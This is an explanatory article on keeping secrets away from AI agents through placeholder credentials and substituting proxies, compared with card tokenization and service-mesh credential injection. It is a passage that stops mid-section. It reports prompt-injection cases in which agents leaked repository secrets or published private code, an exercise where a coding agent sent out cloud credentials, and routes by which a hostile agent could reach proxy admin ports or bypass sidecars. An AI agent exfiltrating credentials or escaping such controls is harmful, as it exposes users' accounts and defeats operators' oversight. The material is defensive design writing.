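# Placeholder credentials and secret-substituting proxies for AI agents

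## Why an agent is given a placeholder instead of a key

A placeholder credential is a string with no value of its own that an AI agent holds in place of a real key, token or password. When the agent sends a request to an outside service, a trusted program on the request's path, called a secret-substituting proxy, replaces the placeholder with the real secret. The service receives an ordinary authenticated request, and the agent gets the answer without ever having had the secret. Several makers of sandboxes (isolated containers or virtual machines in which an agent's commands run) document some version of this under different names. For example, Docker calls the string a sentinel, and others call it a dummy token.

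Agents use a placeholder, a roundabout way to log in to GitHub, because of how they work and how useful a key is to anyone who gets a copy.

### The agent loop

An agent's language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, has to open files and contact servers for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command". If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

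The context window is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models process, not access tokens) a model can handle in one query. People also use the term for the text that currently fills the window. Whatever a command prints, including a key, becomes part of that text. As of January 2026, Codex resent the accumulated conversation with every query, so a key printed once would go back to the model's servers on each later round until the harness condensed the conversation.

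### Bearer credentials

Programs talk to web services in HTTP, a protocol whose requests are mostly plain text: a line naming what the client wants, then a series of headers, each a name and a value. A request asking GitHub which account the caller belongs to looks like this:

```
GET /user HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <the token>
```

The third line is the entire login. If the token is valid, GitHub treats the request as coming from the token's owner. Otherwise, it returns a 401 Unauthorized error, according to GitHub's *Authenticating to the REST API*.

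*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard that defines this header, describes a "Bearer" token as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder doesn't have to prove anything beyond possession, so a copy works as well as the original, from any machine, until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

Agents mostly use credentials of this kind. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue tokens with a limited scope and lifetime.

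The keys are also stored where other programs can read them. According to GitHub's *gh environment*, GitHub's command-line tool, gh, reads its token from an environment variable named GH_TOKEN or GITHUB_TOKEN. A program passes its environment variables on to the programs it starts. Other keys are stored in files. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for operators, lists about a dozen kinds of file that a careless setup exposes, including the .env files where developers keep API keys and database passwords, the plaintext file where git stores its logins, and the AWS credentials file.

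### How a readable key gets out

Keys most commonly leak through debugging output, when a developer prints a token to check that it works and never removes the line. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, from one large marketplace. They searched the code for secrets, ran the suspicious skills in a sandbox with mock credentials, and confirmed leaks in 520. Of the 1,371 flaws they attributed to carelessness, 1,007 were cases of information exposure, mainly through debugging output. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token to the console. This would have mattered little on the developer's own terminal, but an agent's harness captures the output and puts it in the context, where someone can retrieve it by asking.

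*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key in the agent's context is copied into conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Most of these exist to store information rather than keep it secret.

Some leaks are deliberate. In 68 of the skills that Chen and colleagues examined, code sent credentials to an address an attacker controlled. One malicious skill advertised weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and posted the contents to a webhook.

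Another risk is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text that contains instructions and follows them. The text might be a web page, a code comment or a project's README file. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a language model only predicts the next token and draws no inherent line between data and instructions, so it is very possible that the problem will never be fully fixed. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported an attack of this type that the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed in April 2026. The attack worked against coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that ran on GitHub's automation service. According to Ganesan, a crafted pull-request title was enough to hijack the agents, which leaked the repository's secrets through GitHub,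 so the attacker did not need a server to receive them.

Models have become much harder to fool. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark by the testing firm Gray Swan succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But an attacker who can post comments on a public repository can try as many times as they like, and needs only one leaked bearer token to succeed.

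The numbers also don't cover attacks that reach the agent through its user. In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Model-level defences look for instructions that conflict with the user's intent, but here the user had supplied the instructions, so there was nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only controls on the environment work in such a case: rules that block the outgoing request whatever its purpose, and file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach.

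In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta warns that an agent trying to finish a task may give its key to another system that offers to help, even if nobody has tricked it. Posta, who writes for the makers of a gateway that inserts credentials and so has a product to sell, treats prompt injection, theft and accident as the same failure, in which a credential leaves the agent and still works. There are three ways to limit or prevent this. An operator can make credentials expire within minutes, though an attacker can still use them until then. A service can tie each token to a cryptographic key so that a copy alone is useless, but both the issuer and the receiving service must support this, and GitHub's personal tokens, ordinary API keys and most tokens for business software don't have this protection. The third option is to give the agent no credential.

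### One request from end to end

Gondolin, a tool that runs agents' code in small virtual machines, is a convenient example because its documentation is explicit. Suppose an operator wants the agent to use GitHub. In the configuration the operator names a secret, GITHUB_TOKEN, supplies its real value, and lists the one host that may receive it, api.github.com. As Gondolin's *Secrets Handling* describes it, a request then goes like this:

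1. Before the virtual machine starts, the software on the host computer generates a random string beginning with GONDOLIN_SECRET_ and places it in the machine's environment as GITHUB_TOKEN. The real token stays on the host.
2. The model issues a tool call, perhaps a command that asks GitHub which account is logged in. The shell fills in the variable, and the request's third line now reads "Authorization: Bearer" followed by the placeholder.
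3. The request leaves the virtual machine by way of the host, where the proxy compares its destination with the secret's list of hosts. (Traffic to GitHub is encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt the request before it can change anything in it.)
4. The destination is on the list. The proxy replaces the placeholder in the header with the real token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub receives a valid token and returns the account details. The response passes back into the virtual machine, and the harness adds it to the context.

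From the agent's side, the exchange looks like any other successful login. The July 2026 version of Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy* gave users a one-line command to check this. The command sent the placeholder to the same GitHub address, and GitHub accepted the request as coming from the user.

The agent needs a placeholder because much existing software won't send a request unless it finds a credential first. Schmid (2026) explains in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, a walk-through for Google's managed agents, that the gh tool checks for a token before it contacts GitHub. The agent's variable therefore holds the string `dummy_token_to_bypass_cli_check`, which satisfies gh, and the proxy then writes the Authorization header itself. Some systems do without a placeholder. In a test of their company's own product, Kenney and colleagues had code call GitHub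 with no Authorization header, and the call succeeded because a component outside the sandbox had added one.

Now suppose the agent reads a poisoned README and follows its instructions to send GITHUB_TOKEN to the attacker's server. That host is not on the list, so Gondolin blocks the request. Other products let such a request through unchanged, as Infisical's proxy did by default for hosts it had no rule for. The attacker's server would then have received only the placeholder, which microsandbox, another sandbox with the same mechanism, describes as "meaningless" anywhere but at an allowed host. If the attacker copies the placeholder into a request to GitHub from their own computer, no proxy replaces it with the real token, and GitHub returns a 401.

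### Using a credential and possessing it

An agent that holds only a placeholder cannot disclose the real key, but it can still use the access that the key gives.

Anthropic writes that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated", whether by a careless user, an attacker or a model that has found an unexpected path to its goal. This is a much stronger assurance than a low attack rate because it does not depend on the model's behaviour. It fails, however good the proxy is, if a real key is left in a configuration file that the sandbox can read.

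A placeholder hides the key from an agent but does not limit the access that the key grants. Ganesan lists a 2025 incident in which someone planted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent with GitHub access through MCP read the issue, then read its user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. The attack did not require a copy of the token. Every request went to GitHub, which would have been on any list of approved hosts, so a substituting proxy would have inserted the real credential each time. The root cause was a single token that covered every repository the user could reach, and a placeholder for that token would have given the agent the same access.

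Kenney and colleagues come to a similar view of their own product. They scored eight threats before and after its introduction, multiplying likelihood by impact on five-point scales. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with more privileges than it needs fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgments rather than measurements, but the difference is about what one would expect, because a token with write authority still has that authority after it is moved into a vault.

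Letting an agent use a credential without holding it mainly limits where and for how long an attacker can use that credential. The Shai-Hulud worm, which spread in 2025 and 2026, stole GitHub tokens and publishing tokens for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and used them to insert itself into packages that the victims maintained. This worked because the tokens were long-lived and could be used from any machine. An attacker who controls an agent with placeholders has to act through that agent and a proxy that can log and refuse requests, and loses access when the operator shuts down the sandbox. The attacker can still do damage before then, such as deleting a repository.

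Developers had already seen the same distinction between using a key and reading it in ssh-agent, a background program that holds a user's login keys and signs on request. Programs that can reach ssh-agent can authenticate as the user without reading a key file. Infisical's sandbox therefore hid both the key files and ssh-agent's address from the AI agent, because blocking only the files would have let the AI agent log in wherever the user could.

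### What the model sees and what its code sees

"The agent never sees the key" can mean two things. Kenney and colleagues distinguish the context visible to the model from the runtime state visible to the agent. The context is the text of the prompt, the conversation and tool outputs. The runtime state is everything a program running in the sandbox can reach, including environment variables, files and the network.

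Some designs protect only the model's context. For example, a harness may keep a token out of the prompt but leave it in an environment variable so that command-line tools can log in. The token stays out of the conversation logs as long as no command prints it. But the model can write a command that lists the environment variables, and the harness will run it and add the output to the context. Scripts can also read the token without the model's help. Chen and colleagues note that skills running in the user's environment inherit its variables and configuration files without anyone authorising them for a particular credential. In the 2025 attack known as s1ngularity, malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Keeping those secrets out of a context window would not have stopped the malware, which read tokens and keys directly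 from disk and ran AI command-line tools already on the machines to help search for more.

The real credential has to be kept where neither the model nor its code can reach it. A substituting proxy or a tool wrapper (code in the harness that adds the credential to a tool call) can do this if it runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox boundary matters more than the placeholder. Infisical's documentation shows this with a case where a user switched the sandbox off. The proxy still inserted credentials and the agent's environment still held only placeholders, but the agent could open the user's keyring and credential files and read the real credentials.

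## Payment card tokenization and alias proxies

Online shops had a similar problem with card numbers long before AI agents used API keys. A shop needs a customer's card number to take a payment, and may need it again for a repeat order, but a thief can copy the number from any server that stores it. Many shops therefore store a substitute, called a token or an alias, and leave the real number with a specialist company. (This kind of token stands for a card number and is unrelated to login tokens.) Some of these companies also run proxies that replace the substitute with the real number in outgoing requests, as an agent's proxy replaces a placeholder with the real key.

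### The vault and the audit

Businesses that handle card numbers must comply with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) and confirm this in a yearly assessment. The standard covers every system that stores, processes or transmits card data, and every system connected to one of those. A business therefore has less to secure and have assessed if card numbers pass through fewer of its systems.

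In the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011), an application sends a card number and proof of its identity to a tokenization system. The system checks the proof, generates a token, stores the token and card number together in a database called the card data vault, and returns the token. In de-tokenization, an authorised application submits a token, and the system looks up and returns the card number. A shop's order history and customer database then need only the token.

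A system that holds only tokens can fall outside the audit, but only if the shop isolates it from anything that can turn a token back into a card number and keeps passwords to the tokenization system off it. If the system used to hold card numbers, the shop also has to check that no traces of them remain. If the shop can retrieve a card number by presenting a token, its environment stays within the audit.

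The analyst firm Securosis objected that the document listed objectives without making clear which systems were exempt, and concluded that it would never reduce the scope of an audit. This seems too pessimistic for a shop that never retrieves card numbers, but such a shop still needs a way to charge cards, which alias proxies provide.

EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, first published its payment tokenisation specification in 2014. The tokens described above circulate between a shop and its payment companies, but an EMV payment token replaces the card number all the way from the purchase through the card networks to the bank that issued the card. EMVCo says each token is limited, for example to one merchant or one device, so a thief who copies it from one shop should not be able to use it at another.

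### A token for 4111 1111 1111 1111

Developers use 4111 1111 1111 1111 as a test card number because it has the right form, which includes passing the Luhn check, a sum that catches typing errors. The check doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In this number, the 4 and seven of the 1s are doubled and add up to 22, and the other eight 1s bring the total to 30.

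Very Good Security (VGS), a company that stores card data for other businesses, offers about a dozen token formats. VGS's *Aliases* gives an example in which one format turns the test number into 4111119381251111. This alias keeps the length, the first six digits (which identify the issuing bank) and the last four (which customers recognise from receipts). Its Luhn total is 50, a multiple of 10, so an old order system that rejects invalid card numbers will accept it. Changing the twelfth digit from 5 to 6 would raise the total to 51, and the system would reject the alias.

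A shop with old software may need an alias that passes card-number validation. Such an alias looks like a real card number and could even be another customer's. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Tokenization Product Security Guidelines* (2015) call for a reliable way to distinguish the two, since staff who mistake a card number for an alias may leave it unprotected. VGS has one format that deliberately fails the Luhn check so that software can recognise it. Another passes the check but has 19 digits and starts with 99. Designers of agent placeholders face the same trade-off when a program checks a key's format before using it.

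Keeping more of the original number also leaves fewer possible aliases. Fixing the first six and last four digits gives a million ways to fill the middle, and exactly one in ten passes the Luhn check, so each combination of bank prefix and last four digits has 100,000 valid aliases. When VGS has used them all, it issues a generic identifier instead.

### Random tokens and encrypted tokens

A token can be a random value that means nothing without the vault's table, or it can be the encrypted card number. The PCI Security Standards Council notes that only the pairing of a random token with its card number has to stay secret. An encrypted token removes the need to store the card number, because anyone with the key can recover the number from the token.

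The council's test for both compares two attackers. The first has a collection of tokens. The second can choose card numbers and see their tokens, or choose tokens and see their card numbers. Both attackers then get a token that neither has seen before. If the system is sound, the second attacker is no better than the first at guessing any digit of that token's card number.

Random tokens pass this test easily if the random numbers are good, but the vault must be available whenever somebody needs a real card number, and it is an attractive target for thieves. Encrypted tokens need no table, but a stolen key exposes every past and future token made with it. The PCI Security Standards Council also warned in 2011 that an encrypted token is still an encrypted card number and may be subject to further rules. VGS markets its aliases by saying that "there is no encryption key to leak". That is true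 of the alias, but a thief who broke into the vault would not need a key to get the card numbers.

Format-preserving encryption turns a sixteen-digit card number into another sixteen digits, which fit in a card-number field, unlike the string of bytes that ordinary encryption produces. The US standards institute NIST approved two such methods, FF1 and FF3, in Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2016). Both combine a standard cipher with a secret key and a "tweak", an extra input that need not be secret and makes the same digits encrypt differently in different settings.

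The methods are weakest when there are few possible inputs, and researchers found several attacks on such cases. According to the second public draft of the *Recommendation* (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025), NIST responded to Durak and Vaudenay's attack on FF3 by proposing FF3-1, which has a shorter tweak. Beyne then found a weakness in how both versions process the tweak, and the 2025 draft drops FF3 altogether. It keeps FF1, which does not have this flaw. The 2016 edition required at least 100 possible inputs and recommended a million, but the draft requires at least a million. A format that encrypts only the six middle digits of a card has exactly a million possible inputs, which is the minimum the draft allows.

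NIST's catalogue lists the 2016 edition of 800-38G as final and the 2025 text as a draft. Ericsson's *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025) noted that the draft leaves only one approved algorithm and asked NIST to hold a competition for new ones.

An agent's placeholder can be random, as Gondolin's is, so it doesn't need any of this cryptography. Nobody has to recognise an API key by its last four characters, as a customer does with a card number on a receipt.

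### Through the alias proxy and back

A shop that wants to stay out of the audit has to avoid the card number twice: when the customer types it in, and when the shop charges the card. VGS's *HTTPS Proxies* covers both with a pair of proxies. The inbound one stands in front of the shop's server. According to VGS's *Inbound Routes* and a worked exercise, VGS's *Card Security Code Alias Test*, a purchase goes like this:

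1. The shop changes its payment form so that it sends the data to an address at VGS instead of to the shop's own server.
2. A customer enters 4111 1111 1111 1111 and the security code 737, and submits the form.
3. The proxy has a rule that names the field "card-number". It stores the real value in the vault and writes an alias in its place. A second rule does the same for the security code.
4. The proxy forwards the request to the shop. The card number arrives as 4111118052331111 and the security code as a string beginning with tok_sandbox_. The customer's name, the expiry date and the amount are unchanged.

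The shop can store the card alias for years. Card rules are stricter about security codes, so VGS typically keeps those in temporary storage, and their aliases expire after a set time.

To charge the card, the shop uses the outbound proxy, which VGS's *Outbound Routes* describes:

1. The shop's server writes a normal payment request, with the alias where the card number should be, and sends it by way of VGS.
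2. The server logs in to the proxy with a username and password. It also has to trust a certificate from VGS, because the proxy decrypts the request in order to change it.
3. The proxy finds the rule for that payment processor, looks up the alias in the vault and writes the real card number into the request.
4. The proxy sends the request on to the processor, and the response comes back to the shop the same way.

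The shop has now used the card number without retrieving it, but it has a new secret to guard, the proxy password. VGS tells customers to treat this password "like an API key".

Basis Theory, a competitor, has the shop call the proxy directly and state where the request should go. The example for the payment processor Stripe in Basis Theory's *What Is the Proxy?* looks roughly like this:

```
POST /proxy HTTP/1.1
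Host: api.basistheory.com
BT-API-KEY: <the shop's key for Basis Theory>
BT-PROXY-URL: <the address of Stripe's payment API>
Authorization: Bearer <the shop's key for Stripe>

card[number]={{ token: d2cbc1b4... }}
```

The proxy replaces the expression in double braces with the card number and sends the result to Stripe over a new encrypted connection. One request can contain up to 20 tokens, according to Basis Theory's *Invoke Ephemeral Proxy*.

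Evervault uses encryption instead of a table. The shop stores a long encrypted string beginning with "ev:", and a proxy called Relay decrypts it on the way to the processor. Evervault's *Relay* explains that the shop normally replaces the processor's hostname with one from Evervault and lists the fields to decrypt. The shop has the encrypted data but not the means to decrypt it, and Evervault's *Core concepts* claims that an attacker would therefore have to break into both companies to read a card number. That holds for stored data, but an attacker who controls the shop's server can still send requests through Relay. Evervault strongly recommends requiring an API key for any Relay that decrypts data.

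### What carries over to agents

The basic parts of card tokenization carry over directly to AI agents. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes such a setup for the company's Hermes agent. The audit conditions also make good rules for a sandbox, which should have no way to read the vault, no password that opens it, and no forgotten copies of the real keys.

Payment proxies and agent proxies differ mainly in what they protect. In the Stripe request above, the card number is data in the body. Stripe needs it to take the payment but doesn't use it to identify the sender. It identifies the shop by the shop's own Stripe key, which appears in plain text in the Authorization header. The payment proxy keeps the customer's card number off the shop's server, but the server still holds the Stripe key. An agent's proxy has to hide that kind of key from the agent, so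 it works mainly on headers, although some services expect a key in the body.

The difference is mostly in purpose, since the same technology can do both jobs. Evervault lets customers choose which headers to decrypt, and VGS documents how to replace an API key in a header with an alias.

A placeholder for a key is also more dangerous than most card tokens. The PCI Security Standards Council warns about "high-value tokens", which can start a payment by themselves and may be worth as much to a thief as the card. An agent's placeholder is like a high-value token inside the sandbox, because it allows everything the real key does at any approved host. For payments, the council recommends extra controls to detect and prevent fraud, and EMVCo restricts where each token works. The closest equivalent for an agent is a key that the service itself has limited to a few actions.

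Payment proxies can also trust their callers more than agent proxies can, because a shop's server runs code that its developers wrote to send card numbers to a payment processor. So Basis Theory can let the caller name the destination in a header of each request. This would be reckless with an agent, because malicious instructions in a web page could get it to put an attacker's address in that header, and the proxy would send the real secret there. Basis Theory also lets customers turn off such requests and use a fixed list of destinations, a sensible precaution for a shop that becomes necessary when the caller is an agent.

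Responses can also expose the real value to the caller. To show that its outbound proxy works, VGS has developers send an alias to an echo server, which returns whatever it receives, so the real value appears on the developer's screen. A shop's payment code has no reason to do this with a customer's card, but an agent might do it with a key while following instructions in a README. Basis Theory and Evervault return the destination's response unchanged by default, which is reasonable when the destination is a payment processor and the caller is ordinary code.

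## Credential injection by sidecars and service meshes

Companies that run large websites use proxies similar to the payment proxies to keep a program's own passwords and keys out of the program. These sites often consist of many small services that call one another over a network, and each service has to prove its identity. If every team writes its own login code, copies of keys end up in many programs. A sidecar, a helper process that runs beside a service and handles its network connections, can log in for the service.

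Sidecars are common on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on groups of machines. Kubernetes places containers in pods, and the containers in a pod share one network. The blog post *Sidecar Proxy Demystified* explains that this includes the loopback interface, which programs use to reach others on the same machine. An operator can therefore add a proxy to a pod and redirect the service's traffic through it without changing the service's code.

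A service mesh is a group of these proxies under common control. In Istio, a widely used mesh, the sidecar is the open-source proxy Envoy, and a central program called istiod configures the proxies and issues their certificates.

### Mutual TLS and workload identity

When a browser connects to a server over TLS, usually only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates. Each certificate has a matching private key, which its owner uses to sign part of the exchange but never sends. Someone who intercepts the exchange gets nothing they can use to log in later, whereas an intercepted bearer credential can be used immediately.

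SPIFFE, an open standard, gives each program (or "workload") a name, such as spiffe://example.org/billing, to put in its certificate. Its reference implementation, SPIRE, checks facts about a running program, such as the Kubernetes account it runs under, before issuing a certificate, so the program doesn't need an initial password to request its other credentials.

Suppose an orders service calls a billing service. According to Istio's *Security Model*, in the text for version 1.23, the call goes roughly like this:

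1. The orders sidecar asks Istio's certificate authority for a certificate and presents a token for the pod's Kubernetes account. The authority checks the token with Kubernetes and issues a certificate for that identity only.
2. The orders service sends billing an ordinary unencrypted request, which the pod's network rules divert to the sidecar.
3. The orders sidecar opens a mutual TLS connection to the billing sidecar and checks that the certificate it receives belongs to billing.
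4. The billing sidecar checks the caller's certificate, applies any rules about who may call billing, and passes the request on.

By default, the billing sidecar also accepts calls without a certificate, so an operator who wants every caller to prove its identity has to turn on strict enforcement.

With mutual TLS, neither service needs a password for the other, but this only works when both ends accept the mesh's certificates. GitHub's API uses tokens instead, so a sidecar that logs in to GitHub for a service needs a real token to send.

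### Envoy's credential injector

Envoy can add such a token with a filter, a module that processes each HTTP request on its way through the proxy. A shortened configuration, based on the example in Envoy's *Credential injector*, looks like this:

```
- name: envoy.filters.http.credential_injector
  typed_config:
    overwrite: true
    credential:
      name: envoy.http.injected_credentials.generic
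      typed_config:
        credential:
          name: credential-bearer
```

The last line names a secret, which the operator defines elsewhere:

```
- name: credential-bearer
  generic_secret:
    secret:
      inline_string: "Bearer myToken"
```

Envoy writes the secret's value into the Authorization header. It doesn't look for a placeholder, so the service can send its request with no credential. If the service supplies its own Authorization header, Envoy replaces it only when "overwrite" is set to true. Otherwise, Envoy would pass on the dummy token from a tool like GitHub's gh, and GitHub would reject it.

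Because no placeholder marks the requests that need the key, the operator has to attach the filter to the right traffic. Envoy Gateway is a related product that runs Envoy at the entrance to a cluster. Its 2026 instructions, *Credential Injection*, show how to attach the filter to one route or one destination. The filter then adds the credential to every matching request.

The secret can be stored in Envoy's configuration, as above, or in a separate file. Envoy can also fetch it from a secret discovery service, a central server that sends secrets to many proxies. Envoy's *Secret discovery service (SDS)* explains that when a certificate expires, the server pushes a new one and the proxies use it without a restart. SPIRE can act as this server. The filter also has an OAuth mode, in which Envoy holds a client ID and secret, exchanges them for an access token and injects the token.

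### Secretless Broker

Envoy's filter only handles HTTP, but services also log in to databases and remote machines. The security company CyberArk built Secretless Broker to handle all three. The application connects without a password to the broker, a separate process on the same machine. The broker fetches the password from a vault, logs in to the database and relays the traffic.

CyberArk's *Introducing the Secretless Broker open source beta* promised that the broker would make applications "leak-proof" without changes to their code. An application can't log a password it has never received, but it could still leak one if it can read the broker's memory or log in to the vault itself.

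According to Help Net Security's *Secretless Broker*, the tool supports MySQL and PostgreSQL, with SSH and HTTP still in beta. Database logins are harder to broker than HTTP headers, for reasons covered under authentication schemes. CyberArk first expected developers to write a connector for each HTTP service, then noticed that most services authenticate in much the same way. CyberArk's *Secretless Broker* describes a generic connector for which the user specifies only the form of the header. The company wrote example configurations for more than 20 services, including GitHub and Google Maps.

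Secretless Broker was still under development in 2025. The software index Ecosyste.ms recorded a code change on April 2 and 133 open issues. CyberArk also hoped to combine it with SPIFFE. A program would present its SPIFFE identity, and the broker would translate this into whatever password the destination required. Services inside the company could then check certificates while older databases continued to receive passwords.

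### Tokenizer

Tokenizer, a proxy from the cloud host Fly.io, has the client itself store the secret in an encrypted form that only the proxy can decrypt. The client sends the encrypted secret with each request. The proxy decrypts it, adds it to the request and forwards the request to a service such as Stripe.

The proxy therefore needs only a decryption key, not a database of every customer's secrets. As with Evervault's encrypted card numbers, it also has to check who is calling. Otherwise, a thief could use a stolen encrypted secret without being able to read it.

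In February 2026, Deno released a sandbox that gives the code inside it placeholders instead of keys. On Hacker News, a commenter from Fly.io said it was "exactly the tokenizer" and that Fly.io had borrowed the idea too. Another commenter traced the technique to FlowFence, a research system from 2016. The Fly.io commenter warned that the technique's security depends on controlling which parts of a request may change as well as which hosts may receive it. Otherwise, code in the sandbox might put the secret in a field it can later read back from the service, such as a customer's name.

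A participant in the same discussion had already tried Tokenizer with an agent, running Claude Code in a Fly.io sandbox. The sandbox had no access to Fly.io's private network, so it could reach Tokenizer only over the public internet. Checking callers is more important in that setup because anyone can send the proxy a request.

### Injectors that hand over the secret

Some tools that "inject" secrets deliver them to the program itself rather than keeping them from it. Kubernetes can place a secret in a container as a file or an environment variable. CyberArk's *Conjur Open Source* lists a helper that can run as a sidecar and gets the application a valid token for Conjur, CyberArk's vault. The application then has a real credential and can use it to fetch others.

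These tools keep secrets out of source code and make them easier to change, but the running program can still read them, and so can an agent that can run commands alongside it. An operator therefore can't tell from the words "sidecar" and "injection" in a product's description whether the agent can read the key.

Istio used to deliver its Envoy proxies' own keys as files. *Envoy SDS Fortifying Istio Security*, a 2019 talk by Google engineers Liu and Lin, lists the problems with this approach, including that the keys crossed the cluster's network and that Envoy had to restart whenever they changed. Istio moved to the secret discovery service (SDS), which protected the keys better in storage and transit, but they still ended up in a proxy beside the application.

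### When the workload turns hostile

A mesh mainly protects a service from outsiders and other services, and does little to protect a sidecar from the service beside it. Istio advises operators to assume that an attacker who takes over a service also controls its sidecar and has the sidecar's private key.

This is acceptable for most services, because the company's own programmers wrote the code and an attacker has to find a flaw in it first. An attacker who does can impersonate the service they now control, but the other services' sidecars still enforce their own rules.

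An agent differs from an ordinary microservice because it runs code that nobody has reviewed, and a poisoned web page may be enough to make it act against its user. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, an individual proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, adds that an agent chooses which services to call, while a microservice makes the same kinds of calls every day. Besides a certificate for the company's own network, an agent's sidecar may also hold a GitHub token, which works from any computer.

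A hostile agent could start with Envoy's administration interface, which requires no password and can be used to view the proxy's configuration, change its settings or shut it down. Envoy's *Administration interface* recommends that operators ideally allow access only from localhost, the loopback address. This keeps out other machines but not an agent in the same pod, which shares that address. Istio's *Application Requirements* lists the interface's port, 15000, as internal to the pod.

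Reaching the port doesn't necessarily reveal the token. Envoy tries to remove private keys and passwords from the configuration it displays, and operators can restrict which administration pages are available. But the interface can copy passing traffic if the operator has set that up, and a copy taken after injection would contain the real token.

Control of a proxy's settings can be just as useful to an attacker as access to its memory. Mend.io's entry for *CVE-2026-22771* (2026) describes a flaw in Envoy Gateway, since fixed, that let scripts added through a policy leak the proxy's own credentials. An attacker could use those credentials to obtain every secret the proxy used. An agent that can edit its proxy's policies could have done the same.

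The pod's identity is another weak point. Istio notes that a service may be able to read its Kubernetes service account token. If the sidecar uses that token to log in to a vault, the agent could do the same and get the key.

An agent may also be able to bypass the sidecar, because Istio doesn't guarantee that outgoing traffic passes through it. The agent could then send data, such as private source code, without the proxy logging it or restricting where it goes. This wouldn't expose the key, because requests that bypass the proxy don't get a credential.

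### Moving the proxy out of reach

Istio's newer ambient mode moves the proxies out of the pod. A shared component called ztunnel runs on each machine and handles encryption for all the pods there. According to Istio's *Ambient Mode Security Deep Dive*, an attacker who takes over an application no longer also gets the proxy's secrets. Ztunnel works at a lower level than HTTP and can't write an Authorization header, so an operator who wants to inject tokens still needs a separate HTTP proxy. Ztunnel also holds the private keys of every application on its machine, which makes it a more valuable target than a single sidecar.

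Anthropic recommends the same separation for agents. In one of its configurations, the agent's container has no network, only a socket that leads to a proxy on the host. The agent can't bypass this proxy or access its memory, and it can't reach the proxy's administration port unless the operator exposes it. Some agent products do use sidecars, with varying degrees of separation, as described in the discussion of where to insert the secret.

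Anthropic names Envoy with its credential injector as one suitable proxy. This conflicts with Envoy's *Generic Credential (proto)*, which says the part of the filter that adds fixed tokens has an "unknown security posture", restricts it to deployments that trust both the client and the destination, and notes that it has had little production use. Putting Envoy outside the sandbox doesn't resolve the conflict, because the client is still an agent that may be hostile. The label indicates a lack of assurance rather than a known flaw, and adding a header is a simple operation. But an operator who follows Anthropic's advice is using the filter in a way its developers don't vouch for.

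Envoy has since added another method, in which the operator writes %SECRET(name)% in a header template and Envoy fills in the value. Its developers intend this method to withstand untrusted clients, but Envoy's *Threat model* still listed it as alpha in October 2026, and Envoy supports alpha features only in trusted deployments.

A proxy outside the sandbox also has to decide which requests should receive a credential. Mutual TLS can identify the calling agent, which matters when several agents share a proxy, since one might otherwise use another's key. But the certificate is equally valid whether the agent is following its user's instructions or an attacker's. Hartman's proposal, which expired in September 2026, uses SPIRE to identify agents and then has a separate component check each request against the operator's policy and the agent's usual behaviour. The agent has to state why it is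 requesting access, but the component doesn't assume the stated reason is true.

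## How placeholder tokens are designed

A placeholder lets software that requires a key run without holding the real one. In most products it also identifies which secret the proxy should insert and where, and in a few it works as a password for the proxy itself. Its format depends largely on which of these functions it serves.

### What the agent holds

Many sandbox makers generate a random string with a recognisable prefix. Gondolin's placeholders start with GONDOLIN_SECRET_, the one in Daytona's *Secrets* starts with dtn_secret_, and Deno's example starts with DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_, followed by a long run of hexadecimal digits. The random part means nothing by itself, so the proxy keeps a table that maps each placeholder to its secret.

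Other products use readable placeholders. According to microsandbox's *Secrets*, the default placeholder is `$MSB_` followed by the name of the environment variable, so `OPENAI_API_KEY` contains `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY`. The guide *Inject secrets and harden a box* for BoxLite, another sandbox, gives the example `<BOXLITE_SECRET:openai>`.

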